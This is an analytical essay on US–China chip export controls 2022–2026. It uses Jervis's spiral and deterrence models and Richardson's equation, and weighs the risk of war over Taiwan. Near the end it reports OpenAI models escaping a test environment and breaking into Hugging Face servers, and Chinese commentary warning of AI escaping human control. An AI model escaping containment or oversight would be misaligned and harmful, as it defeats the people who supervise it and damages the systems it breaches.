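Jervis's work contrasts two ways governments misjudge their rivals, and a teaching note from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, sets them out side by side. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. Concessions would then be safer, but the first government decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation.

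In the deterrence model, the mistake is to concede, because the rival concludes that its threats worked, demands more, and may ignore a later, serious warning. The classic example is Neville Chamberlain's bargain with Hitler at Munich in 1938. According to Good Authority, a political science website, Jervis's view was that "it depends" which model is right.

According to the teaching note, firmness is safer if the rival secretly wants more than it asks for, or if what it asks for would help it take more later. Advanced chips and chipmaking machines meet the second condition, since a country can use them to build stronger AI and better chips, and this is a good argument for the American controls. The note adds that concessions may be safer when the rival sincerely considers its demands fair. Chinese officials describe buying chips as ordinary trade, and if they mean it, American firmness is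 likely to look like malice to them. So in this case, one condition favors firmness and another may favor concessions.

The note also explains why governments are slow to notice a spiral. They underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks, believe the other side forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. So when the other side retaliates, they see it as an unprovoked attack.

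### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the causes of war in equations. For one of two rivals, his arms race equation is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Richardson applied his model to military spending, but Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that x and y can also stand for hostility. Here x is one country's hostility, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's hostility. The number a measures restraint. Hostility is a burden, so a country with a lot of it has more reason to hold back. The constant g is standing grievance, which persists even if the rival does nothing. A second equation of the same form describes the rival.

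Suppose two similar rivals start out equally hostile, and each has a grievance (g) of 1 and a restraint (a) of 0.8. Their hostility stops changing when it reaches g ÷ (a − k), where k is how strongly each reacts to the other's hostility. If k is 0.2, that level is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. If k is 0.6, it is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If k is greater than a, reaction always outweighs restraint and hostility grows without limit.

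Stronger reactions can therefore triple the level of hostility without causing a runaway spiral. If k jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, hostility rises from 1.7 by about 0.6 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and eventually levels off at 5. If k jumps to 0.9 instead, the spiral is a runaway one, and the yearly rises are about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Hostility grows at first in both cases, so an observer could tell them apart only by checking whether successive increases were shrinking or growing.

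A runaway spiral also requires both countries to react to each other. Hostility grows without limit only if the product of their reaction numbers exceeds the product of their restraint numbers. Suppose the United States barely reacts to China, with k at 0.1, while China reacts to the United States with k at 1, which is more than its own restraint of 0.8. The products are then 0.1 and 0.64, so hostility levels off, at about 1.7 for the United States and 3.3 for China.

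These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Smith reports that researchers have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind in data on military spending. India and Pakistan fitted better than most, but only until about the time both tested nuclear weapons. Rising spending on both sides may also have separate domestic causes and only look like action and reaction. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equation is still useful here because it distinguishes hostility that settles at a higher level from hostility that keeps rising.

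### The record from 2022 to 2025

If the controls have set off a spiral of hostility, we would expect Beijing to blame Washington more harshly and respond more strongly after each round. We would also expect American concessions to ease Beijing's hostility, and the conflict to spread from trade into other areas, especially military ones. Under the deterrence model, concessions would instead lead to new demands, and a firm response would make the other side back down.

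Cui Fan, a trade expert at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave a detailed Chinese account of the 2025 exchanges, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Cui also advises MOFCOM, so his account is partly a defence of Chinese policy, but most of it is a record of public actions and their dates.

| US or allied move | Chinese reply | Delay | Field of the reply | How the round ended |
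|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip rules | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | About two months | Trade law | US rules stayed |
| 31 March 2023: Japanese limits on chipmaking tools | Security review of Micron, then a partial ban in May | Hours | Government purchasing | Both sides' measures stayed |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days | Minerals | Both sides' measures stayed |
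| 17 October 2023: tighter US chip limits | Licences for graphite | 3 days | Minerals | Both sides' measures stayed |
| 2 December 2024: US limits on memory and more tools | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 day | Minerals, military supplies | US rules stayed; China suspended the ban after Busan |
| 2 April 2025: US tariff of 34 percent | Equal tariff; licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Tariffs, minerals | Geneva tariff truce, 12 May |
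| 13 May 2025: warning about Huawei's AI chips, then curbs on other exports | Condemnation and a threat | 2 days | Words | London framework, 10 June |
| 12 September 2025: US blacklists 23 Chinese companies | Two investigations into US chip trade | 1 day | Trade law | New measures within days |
| 29 September 2025: 50 percent rule | Worldwide licensing of rare earth products | 10 days | Minerals | Both sides suspended their rules after Busan |

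### From a complaint to a worldwide rule

Beijing's first response was weak. CSIS reports that it complained to the World Trade Organization and began to hold up nearly all mergers involving American chip companies. It took six months to single out a large American chipmaker. *China struggles to retaliate against U.S. chip controls* (McDonald, 2023) reports that China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the biggest American maker of memory chips, within hours of Japan's announcement in March 2023. CSIS estimated that Micron could lose $3.3 billion a year in sales. Digital Watch's *China eyes countermeasures against US chip curbs* notes that Beijing later barred government purchases from the company.

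China probably held back more out of weakness than goodwill. McDonald points out that it was importing more than $300 billion worth of chips a year and assembling most of the world's smartphones, so retaliation could easily have disrupted its own factories. Beijing usually retaliated by shutting foreign companies out of its market, but the South China Morning Post observed that this was not very effective when China badly needed what those companies sold. In July 2023 Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in Time that the Biden administration believed it had "escalation dominance", meaning that China could hurt America only by hurting itself more.

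In the same month, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and produced mainly in China. It was soon replying to American controls within days. *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, by Luck and Gray, studied four exchanges between August 2020 and February 2025 and concluded that Chinese export controls had largely developed in direct response to American ones. But Luck and Gray chose cases in which China had replied, and Washington blacklisted many Chinese companies in those years without provoking a comparable reply.

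The exchange of December 2024 was harsher on both sides. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found the American rules "remarkably candid" about their aim to "impair" Chinese production. The day after the rules were issued, Beijing stopped approving sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and banned exports to the American military of goods with both civilian and military uses. It also tried to stop companies in other countries from passing the minerals on, copying a method Washington had long used. Rhodium thought Beijing wanted to discourage America's partners from joining the controls. The same motive would explain why Beijing's 2023 measures came so soon after the Japanese and Dutch announcements.

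China's responses grew, as they would in a spiral of hostility, but its legal means of responding grew too. China had no general export control law until December 2020, and the regulations that let it control goods made abroad took effect only in December 2024. With these new powers, its responses would have grown in much the same way even if its hostility had stayed constant.

It is also hard to find an American chip rule from the first two years that responded to Chinese retaliation. Washington tightened its limits in October 2023 to close gaps in the 2022 rules, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In Richardson's terms, China reacted to the United States much more strongly than the reverse, and a one-sided reaction does not produce a runaway spiral.

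That changed in late May 2025, when each government was using export controls to respond to the other's. Ganglani (2026) recalls in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that Beijing had responded to American tariffs in April partly by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and that the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Late in May, Washington restricted exports to China of ethane (a raw material for plastics) and chip-design software, and paused licences to supply China's state aircraft maker. Cui cites foreign press reports that Washington did so because it thought Beijing was approving rare earth exports too slowly.

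### Four weeks in the autumn of 2025

Negotiators met four times between May and September, in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid. On 12 September, two days before the Madrid talks, Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. Beijing responded the next day with two investigations, one into whether American companies were selling certain chips too cheaply in China and the other into American discrimination against Chinese chips since 2018. On 16 September, just after the talks, Washington added 11 more Chinese organisations. On 25 September, Beijing put six American organisations on its own lists.

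The 50 percent rule followed on 29 September. Cui estimates that it raised the number of Chinese organisations under American restrictions from just over 1,100 to many thousands. MOFCOM called the rule "extremely malicious in nature". On 30 September, the Dutch government froze management rights at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Cui blames the freeze on American pressure. On 8 October, Washington listed 16 more Chinese companies. Cui counts about 20 new American restrictions since Madrid.

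On 9 October MOFCOM issued seven announcements. They covered rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, lithium batteries and the hard materials used in cutting tools, and they blacklisted 14 American organisations. The most far-reaching announcement applied Chinese law to goods made abroad. If listed Chinese rare earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the value of certain foreign products, the maker would need Beijing's permission to export them. The announcement also had its own 50 percent rule.

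The following day, President Trump threatened to add a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. Most of the Chinese controls would not take effect until 8 November or 1 December, so both governments had left themselves a few weeks to bargain.

### Was it an escalation?

Cui argues that Beijing was responding in kind. The United States had asserted control over foreign goods made with its technology since 1959, and in October 2022 it decided that any American content was enough to bring some goods bound for China under its controls. China controlled about 900 kinds of goods, while the United States controlled about 3,000. China had 74 American organisations on its control list and had lifted or suspended the restrictions on some of them. The United States had listed about 1,119 organisations from mainland China. China's rare earth rules also did not name the United States as a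 target.

American officials said the Chinese announcements came "out of the blue". An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations argued that an equivalent American measure would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of any chip made with American technology. Cui replied that Beijing could instead copy the American system more closely, granting licences easily to friendly countries and refusing the United States almost automatically, and asked whether Washington would prefer that.

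Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. The Chinese rules were narrow compared with the whole American system, but they went much further than China's earlier replies, and a spiral depends on whether each reply exceeds the last. Cui also weakens his case by writing that Chinese reciprocity need not be equal in scale, because a government that reserves the right to reply with more than it received is doing more than matching.

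A senior American official told the *Financial Times* that Beijing could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and had used the American 50 percent rule as an excuse. Cui largely concedes the first point. At a meeting in October 2019, three years before the chip controls, the party called for laws that reach beyond China's borders, and Chinese lawmakers then spent five years writing them. So the American rule probably explains the timing of Beijing's rules better than their content. This also illustrates Smith's warning that preparations at home can look like a reaction to a rival.

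The two governments' surprise fits the spiral model well. Adding a few Chinese companies to a list had become routine for American officials, so they did not expect such a large response. Beijing saw the same steps as a campaign that resumed whenever talks went well. "What's really surprising is Washington's surprise," Cui wrote. But Cui makes the same mistake, describing each Chinese measure as forced on Beijing and hardly considering how a worldwide licensing rule would look to a carmaker in Ohio.

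Chinese and American officials disagreed about whether Beijing had given notice. China said it had warned Washington through a channel for discussing export controls, while the American trade representative claimed to be surprised. Cui suspects that both were telling the truth and that the warning never reached the right department.

### Blame and concessions

Chinese blame rose and fell with events rather than hardening steadily. In May 2025 MOFCOM condemned the warning about Huawei's chips as "a typical act of unilateral bullying", and by late September it was accusing Washington of malice. Its language became milder after the truce. When the ministries objected to the remote-access rule a year later, they did not use the word "containment". The share of Chinese survey respondents who believed the US was trying to contain China was also slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024.

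The effect of concessions is harder to judge because they usually came alongside other measures. On 12 May 2025 the two governments published their Geneva agreement to cancel most of the new tariffs. The agreement had little chance to ease hostility, because the next day the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American law. After MOFCOM objected, Washington softened the announcement to a warning about risks but left the underlying guidance unchanged.

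The London talks in June are a better test. Washington had always maintained that export controls were a national security matter and therefore not negotiable, but in London it agreed to lift several in return for rare earths. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had responded to Beijing's complaints about the controls. Beijing at first seemed hopeful that more would follow, but Cui noticed the optimism fading in July and August, even as Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume.

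In an August letter, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, proposed letting China buy chips only slightly better than its own, while keeping its total computing power below a tenth of America's. The letter gave Chinese readers a reason to see chip sales as a way of keeping China behind, though Moolenaar was not speaking for the administration.

China made concessions of its own. On 12 August 2025 it lifted restrictions on 12 American organisations and suspended them for 16 others. A month later Washington blacklisted the 23 Chinese companies. An official in Beijing could easily have concluded that concessions invite pressure, as the deterrence model predicts. American officials could have drawn the same conclusion from the rare earth shortages that followed the Geneva agreement. When both governments believe that only firmness works, they may create a spiral even though neither believes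 in the spiral model.

### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, three weeks after the Chinese announcements. According to Ganglani, Trump agreed to lower tariffs, while Beijing agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy soybeans again and pause its latest rare earth controls. Washington also suspended the 50 percent rule for a year.

Each of Jervis's models describes only part of the episode. The Chinese measures provoked a tariff threat, as the spiral model predicts, and then helped bring about an American retreat, as the deterrence model predicts. American pressure had worked similarly in May, when it was followed by both Chinese anger and a Chinese promise to approve more exports.

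The truce removed the newest restrictions but left most of the older ones in place, including American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools and the Chinese licence requirement of April 2025. Each government still restricted far more of what the other wanted to buy than it had in the summer of 2022, which is consistent with restrictions settling at a higher level.

De-escalation has also been reciprocal. In early November 2026, Washington extended its suspension of the 50 percent rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that days later China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls by two months. China later extended its pause on the December 2024 minerals ban too, which The News International's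 *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes as an effort to avoid escalation.

By early December 2026 Beijing had answered the remote-access rule with a threat but no countermeasure, a smaller reply than its previous one. That fits a plateau better than a runaway spiral, but one reply is little to go on, and the calm could be a pause between rounds. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) built mathematical models of conflict between states that cannot see each other's actions clearly, and found that mistrust can produce cycles of hostility as well as spirals. The US and China may be in such a cycle, since they fought and made up every few months in 2025.

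The conflict spread, but mostly within the economy. It moved from chips to minerals, batteries, aircraft parts and shipping, and it drew in the Netherlands and Japan. In October 2025, both governments imposed port fees. The clearest military element was a trade restriction, China's ban on selling goods to the American military. None of the responses in these rounds involved troops, warships or weapons.

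### Tariffs, Taiwan and older grievances

Some of the hostility had earlier causes. The ZTE affair of 2018 convinced China's leaders that they could not depend on American chips. In April 2020, two and a half years before the chip rules, Xi told a party commission that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, to build "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities" against anyone who cut off its supplies. The speech, which CSIS quotes, reads almost like a plan for China's 2025 rare earth controls.

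According to CSIS, the Biden administration used this history to justify its policy. It reasoned that if China was going to pursue self-reliance no matter what, Washington had little more to lose by provoking it and might as well try to make the effort fail. The argument is reasonable if Chinese hostility had already reached its limit, but China's responses over the next three years suggest that it had not.

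Tariffs were the immediate cause of China's most effective measure, its licensing requirement for rare earth exports. China imposed it in April 2025, two days after Trump announced a 34 percent tariff, and Washington had issued no major chip rule that week. The dispute over the licences then led to the US curbs on software and aircraft parts in May. Without the tariffs, China might have kept responding to chip controls as it did in 2023, with measures that were irritating but did not stop factories.

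Taiwan is another source of hostility. In August 2022, two months before the chip rules, Beijing broke off several military talks with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. CSIS expected Washington to impose a complete chip embargo if China invaded Taiwan, so Chinese military planners would want a domestic supply of chips even without peacetime restrictions.

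The blame cannot be divided into fixed shares, though, because standing grievance and reaction multiply each other's effects in Richardson's equation. With restraint at 0.8, raising the grievance from 1 to 1.5 lifts hostility from 1.7 to 2.5 if reactions are weak (k = 0.2), but from 5 to 7.5 if they are strong (k = 0.6). A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs may therefore do more damage once the two governments have learned to answer each other's export controls within days.

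### Why the climb stopped

By October 2025, both governments could do serious harm to each other's industries. Allen's claim of American escalation dominance no longer held, because China had found a product that American factories could not quickly replace. The Tsinghua scholar Da Wei calls this situation "mutual assured disruption". In the equation, more harm from hostility means more restraint, so a rises. Even with k at 0.9, raising a from 0.8 to 1.2 makes hostility level off at about 3.3 instead of growing endlessly.

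Domestic pressure also restrained escalation. Bradford and colleagues, writing before the Busan truce, predicted that commercial and political interests at home would act as "braking forces" on the technology contest and make it alternate between escalation and de-escalation. The rest of 2025 went much as they expected. In November 2026 Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, said that Beijing wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as it could, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

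Jervis's theory gives a reason to call it fragile. He thought cooperation was most likely when states would lose a great deal if it broke down but little if the other side cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what its rivals did because it was an island, while Austria, which had strong neighbours, could not safely do so. The United States and China would both lose heavily from a breakdown, but each is also badly exposed if the other suddenly cuts off supplies, which makes them more like Austria than Britain.

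Each country is therefore trying to depend less on the other, China by making its own chips and the United States by finding other sources of rare earths. These aims are defensive, but achieving them would weaken the restraint that brought both governments to Busan. CSIS argued in 2023 that the United States would win this race, since new mines and refineries mainly require political will, whereas China lacks the technology to make advanced chipmaking machines. If so, China will lose its leverage first, which gives it a reason to use that leverage before then.

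Cui suggested a more modest way to avoid escalation, a standstill in which neither government introduces new restrictions before or during talks. Standstills are standard practice in trade negotiations. One would have prevented the American blacklisting two days before the Madrid talks and the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. It would also have prevented the Chinese announcements of 9 October, which did more than any complaint to make Washington suspend the 50 percent rule.

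## Has the containment reading made war more likely?

Many Chinese writers believe that Washington wants to hold their country back, but very few have argued in public that China should respond with force. The best-known exception is the economist Chen Wenling, who said in 2022 that Beijing should seize TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, if the West imposed crushing sanctions. Chen spoke four months before the chip controls began, and no senior official is known to have taken up the idea. The controls could still make war more likely if they changed what China stood to gain or lose in Taiwan, or convinced Chinese leaders that waiting would weaken their position.

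### "We must seize TSMC"

Chen was chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research institute under the state planning agency. Business Insider dates the speech to 30 May 2022, and the Japan Times (2022) reports that a finance institute at Renmin University hosted it. According to the Japan Times, Chen said that if the United States and its allies imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan", and China must seize TSMC in particular as it rebuilt its supply chains.

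That is a demanding condition. Western governments had just frozen much of Russia's central bank reserves and cut many of its banks off from international payments, and no American chip rule is nearly that severe. But Sullivan, like the Chinese speakers, treated Russia as a precedent in his speech that September.

eeNews Europe suggested that the speech might be a warning to Washington and a reply to an American military paper. The paper had proposed deterring an invasion by making the destruction of TSMC's factories its automatic consequence. Chen's post was closer to government than a university chair, but the remark was not official policy.

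### What officials say about TSMC

Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office often talks about TSMC and complains that the United States is taking the company. In March 2025 its spokesperson Chen Binhua called TSMC "a fat piece of meat on the chopping block", according to Global Times, and mocked Taiwan's ruling party for welcoming the company's transformation into "USMC". That December he accused the island's leaders of eroding its industrial foundations, according to Xinhua's *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths* (2025).

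A second spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, called a US–Taiwan trade agreement a "selling-oneself contract". He said the $500 billion of promised investment equalled about 80 percent of Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University. According to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, the office responded to a question about TSMC's expansion in Arizona by accusing Taiwan's government of destroying the roots of the island's industry to "seek independence by relying on external forces".

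In these remarks, the officials treat the loss of chip factories as a symptom of Taiwanese separatism. They do not say that American controls have given China a reason to take the factories. When Xi gave Biden his red lines in Lima, he listed Taiwan separately from China's "development right". In November 2026, Xinhua and Global Times reported threats of economic measures over the remote-access rule, with no mention of Taiwan or force.

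Chinese publications rarely connect the chip controls to an attack on Taiwan or its timing. This is weak evidence about military plans, which are secret, and censors may discourage articles that would alarm Taiwan's partners. But Chinese writers have discussed many other ways to retaliate, from restricting rare earth exports to investigating American companies. If many of them saw attacking Taiwan as an answer to the controls, more would probably have hinted at it.

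### Taiwan's factories

The American technology writer Ben Thompson argues that selling China advanced chips lowers the risk of an invasion. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion recorded in August 2025, reports that the idea had reached the Trump administration and Congress. The reasoning is that Chinese companies that depend on TSMC would suffer if a war wrecked it, and would have less to lose if Washington cut them off. A cutoff would also make the American proposal to destroy TSMC's factories a weaker deterrent, because the threat works only if Beijing wants them intact.

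In Chen Wenling's version, the factories are a prize, which is less plausible. TSMC relies on machines, spare parts and materials from American, European and Japanese suppliers, who would stop deliveries in a war. Its engineers might flee or refuse to work. Even if Chinese troops held every building, they might be unable to produce advanced chips. In August 2022, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, asked why anyone would "jump again into another trap" after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Fortune (2022).

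The argument that China has less to lose does not depend on working factories, but it exaggerates how far Washington has cut China off. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that almost any Chinese company could still have TSMC make its chips, as long as they were not AI chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, added that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan go into smartphones and personal computers. A war would put China's access to all these chips at risk.

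The programme's host, Jordan Schneider, thought AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind. He expected the leader to care more about politics in Beijing and Taipei, whether the army was too corrupt to fight well, how willing Americans were to defend Taiwan, and whether Japan would let them fight from its territory. He also thought a large American lead in AI might prevent a war by making a Chinese victory look impossible. Heim accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

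Schneider is probably right about the ranking, since Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed. A minor consideration can still matter when the larger ones are evenly balanced, but then a change in any of those larger ones would matter at least as much.

### Fear of permanent inferiority

A government may also go to war because it expects to be weaker later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Chinese scholars who use power transition theory usually worry that America will strike first to protect its position. But if the controls left China permanently behind in a technology that decides wars, Beijing would have a similar motive to strike first.

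The answer then depends on how Beijing expects its chances to change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese leaders think an attack on Taiwan would have a 50 percent chance of success today. They expect the chance in ten years to be 30 percent if China has fallen behind for good, and 60 percent if it has caught up. Waiting therefore lowers their chance by 20 points in the first case and raises it by 10 in the second. If they are unsure which will happen, waiting is as good as attacking now once they put the probability of catching up at two-thirds. The real threshold is lower, because even a successful war would be ruinous and a government that waits may never have to fight one.

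Many Chinese writers are confident enough to wait. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (September 2026), Zhou Li described the gap with the United States in frontier AI as steadily narrowing. He cited a run of Chinese models released that summer, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth of 189. Zhou also wrote that the industry now sees electricity as a tighter limit on AI than chips. That would favour China, which has been adding power capacity quickly.

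Epoch AI's researchers are much less optimistic about Chinese chips. But the decision to wait depends more on what Chinese leaders believe than on whether they are right. The risk of war would grow if the remote-access rule widened the gap between US and Chinese models so much that nobody in Beijing could still believe Zhou's account.

Taiwan would still be at some risk if China learned to make its own advanced chips. China would have less reason to fear being left behind, which is one motive for war. But it would also be less deterred from invading, because it would lose less if a war destroyed TSMC and could better survive the chip embargo that would probably follow.

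### Official writing on superintelligence

Chinese leaders would fear permanent inferiority most if they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Official Chinese writing has started to discuss such AI seriously, but mostly as a danger to everyone.

In January 2026, *People's Daily* discussed superintelligent AI with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). In July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and the sceptic Yann LeCun. It sided with those who consider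 the risk real, and said America's market-led approach put too little emphasis on safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that by September policymakers in Beijing were preparing for some of the dangers American researchers had warned of.

*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, hours before Washington issued the remote-access rule. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), or very rapid AI progress, AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI gives commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

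The same essay links these dangers to the chip controls. Without naming the United States, it accuses "individual countries" of imposing round after round of unilateral export controls, which it says have eroded trust between the major powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on limiting military AI or assessing risks together. The journal's website published a short version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen summit. The short version kept the warning about human survival and left out the complaint about export controls, though this may only reflect where the editors cut the text.

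Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his comment and adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that the essay does not call for slower development. The essay proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

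None of this reads like preparation for a race that only one country can win. But official writers have an interest in presenting China as the responsible power, and a government planning to race would have good reason not to announce it.

Chinese reactions to the American phrase "super intelligence" were calmer still. When Trump adopted it, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name, arguing that it does nothing about AI's poor economic returns. He said heavy spending has raised productivity in the technology sector but hardly anywhere else. In November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the remote-access rule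 using its official title, which includes the phrase. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered with the usual charges about national security and trade and, in Xinhua's report, did not mention superintelligence.

### "Minimum guardrails"

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risk while still arguing about chips. On 26 September 2026, during Xi's visit to the United States, they agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and planned its next session for November, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both had a strong interest in it and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as opposing strong regulation of the technology.

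The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little, so most of what is known comes from the American side. Xi and Biden had already agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described sounds broader, but neither government has published a text.

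On the day of the summit, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour to discuss nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might prove historic or be quickly forgotten. Vague promises don't prevent wars, but if China's leaders had expected the American lead to become permanent and intolerable, they would probably have asked for more than such promises, or refused to talk while Washington was tightening the controls.

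### The dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues think the greater danger lies ahead, if the two countries come to believe they are racing to superintelligence. The United States might lose such a race, or the race might set off a war. Or both countries might neglect safety in their hurry, build an AI they could not control, and lose to it.

Their argument about war extends the security dilemma to AI. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles, so both governments might enter a crisis expecting to win. Military AI would leave them less time to think. Each might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so lose confidence in its own nuclear deterrent. Taiwan makes these risks worse because it produces so many of the world's advanced chips and the two countries already quarrel over it.

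Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, a point they take partly from RAND Corporation researchers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively.

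The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that nuclear powers could take to protect their weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Their reply is sound, but the danger then depends on what leaders believe, and there is little public evidence that Xi has this fear.

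Rendall and colleagues themselves find no clear sign that China is racing, and blame American companies and commentators for most of the talk of a race. Miller made a similar point in 2025, noting that SMIC was still using much of its best production capacity for smartphone chips. This evidence is becoming dated, because Huawei's output of AI chips has since grown and the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI that matches humans but not AI that far surpasses them. If so, their expectations could change quickly.

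The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same dangers but recommends the opposite policy. He argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe without being overtaken. This is the best safety argument for chip controls. Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe. They would rather have the two countries share safety research, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

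Aschenbrenner's plan would be safer if Beijing had some assurance about what Washington would do with a decisive lead. Sullivan offered no such assurance when he called for the largest possible lead, and a Chinese official who already believes the US is trying to contain China would expect the worst. Sharing safety research would not resolve that uncertainty, but it would not require either government to give up any chips.
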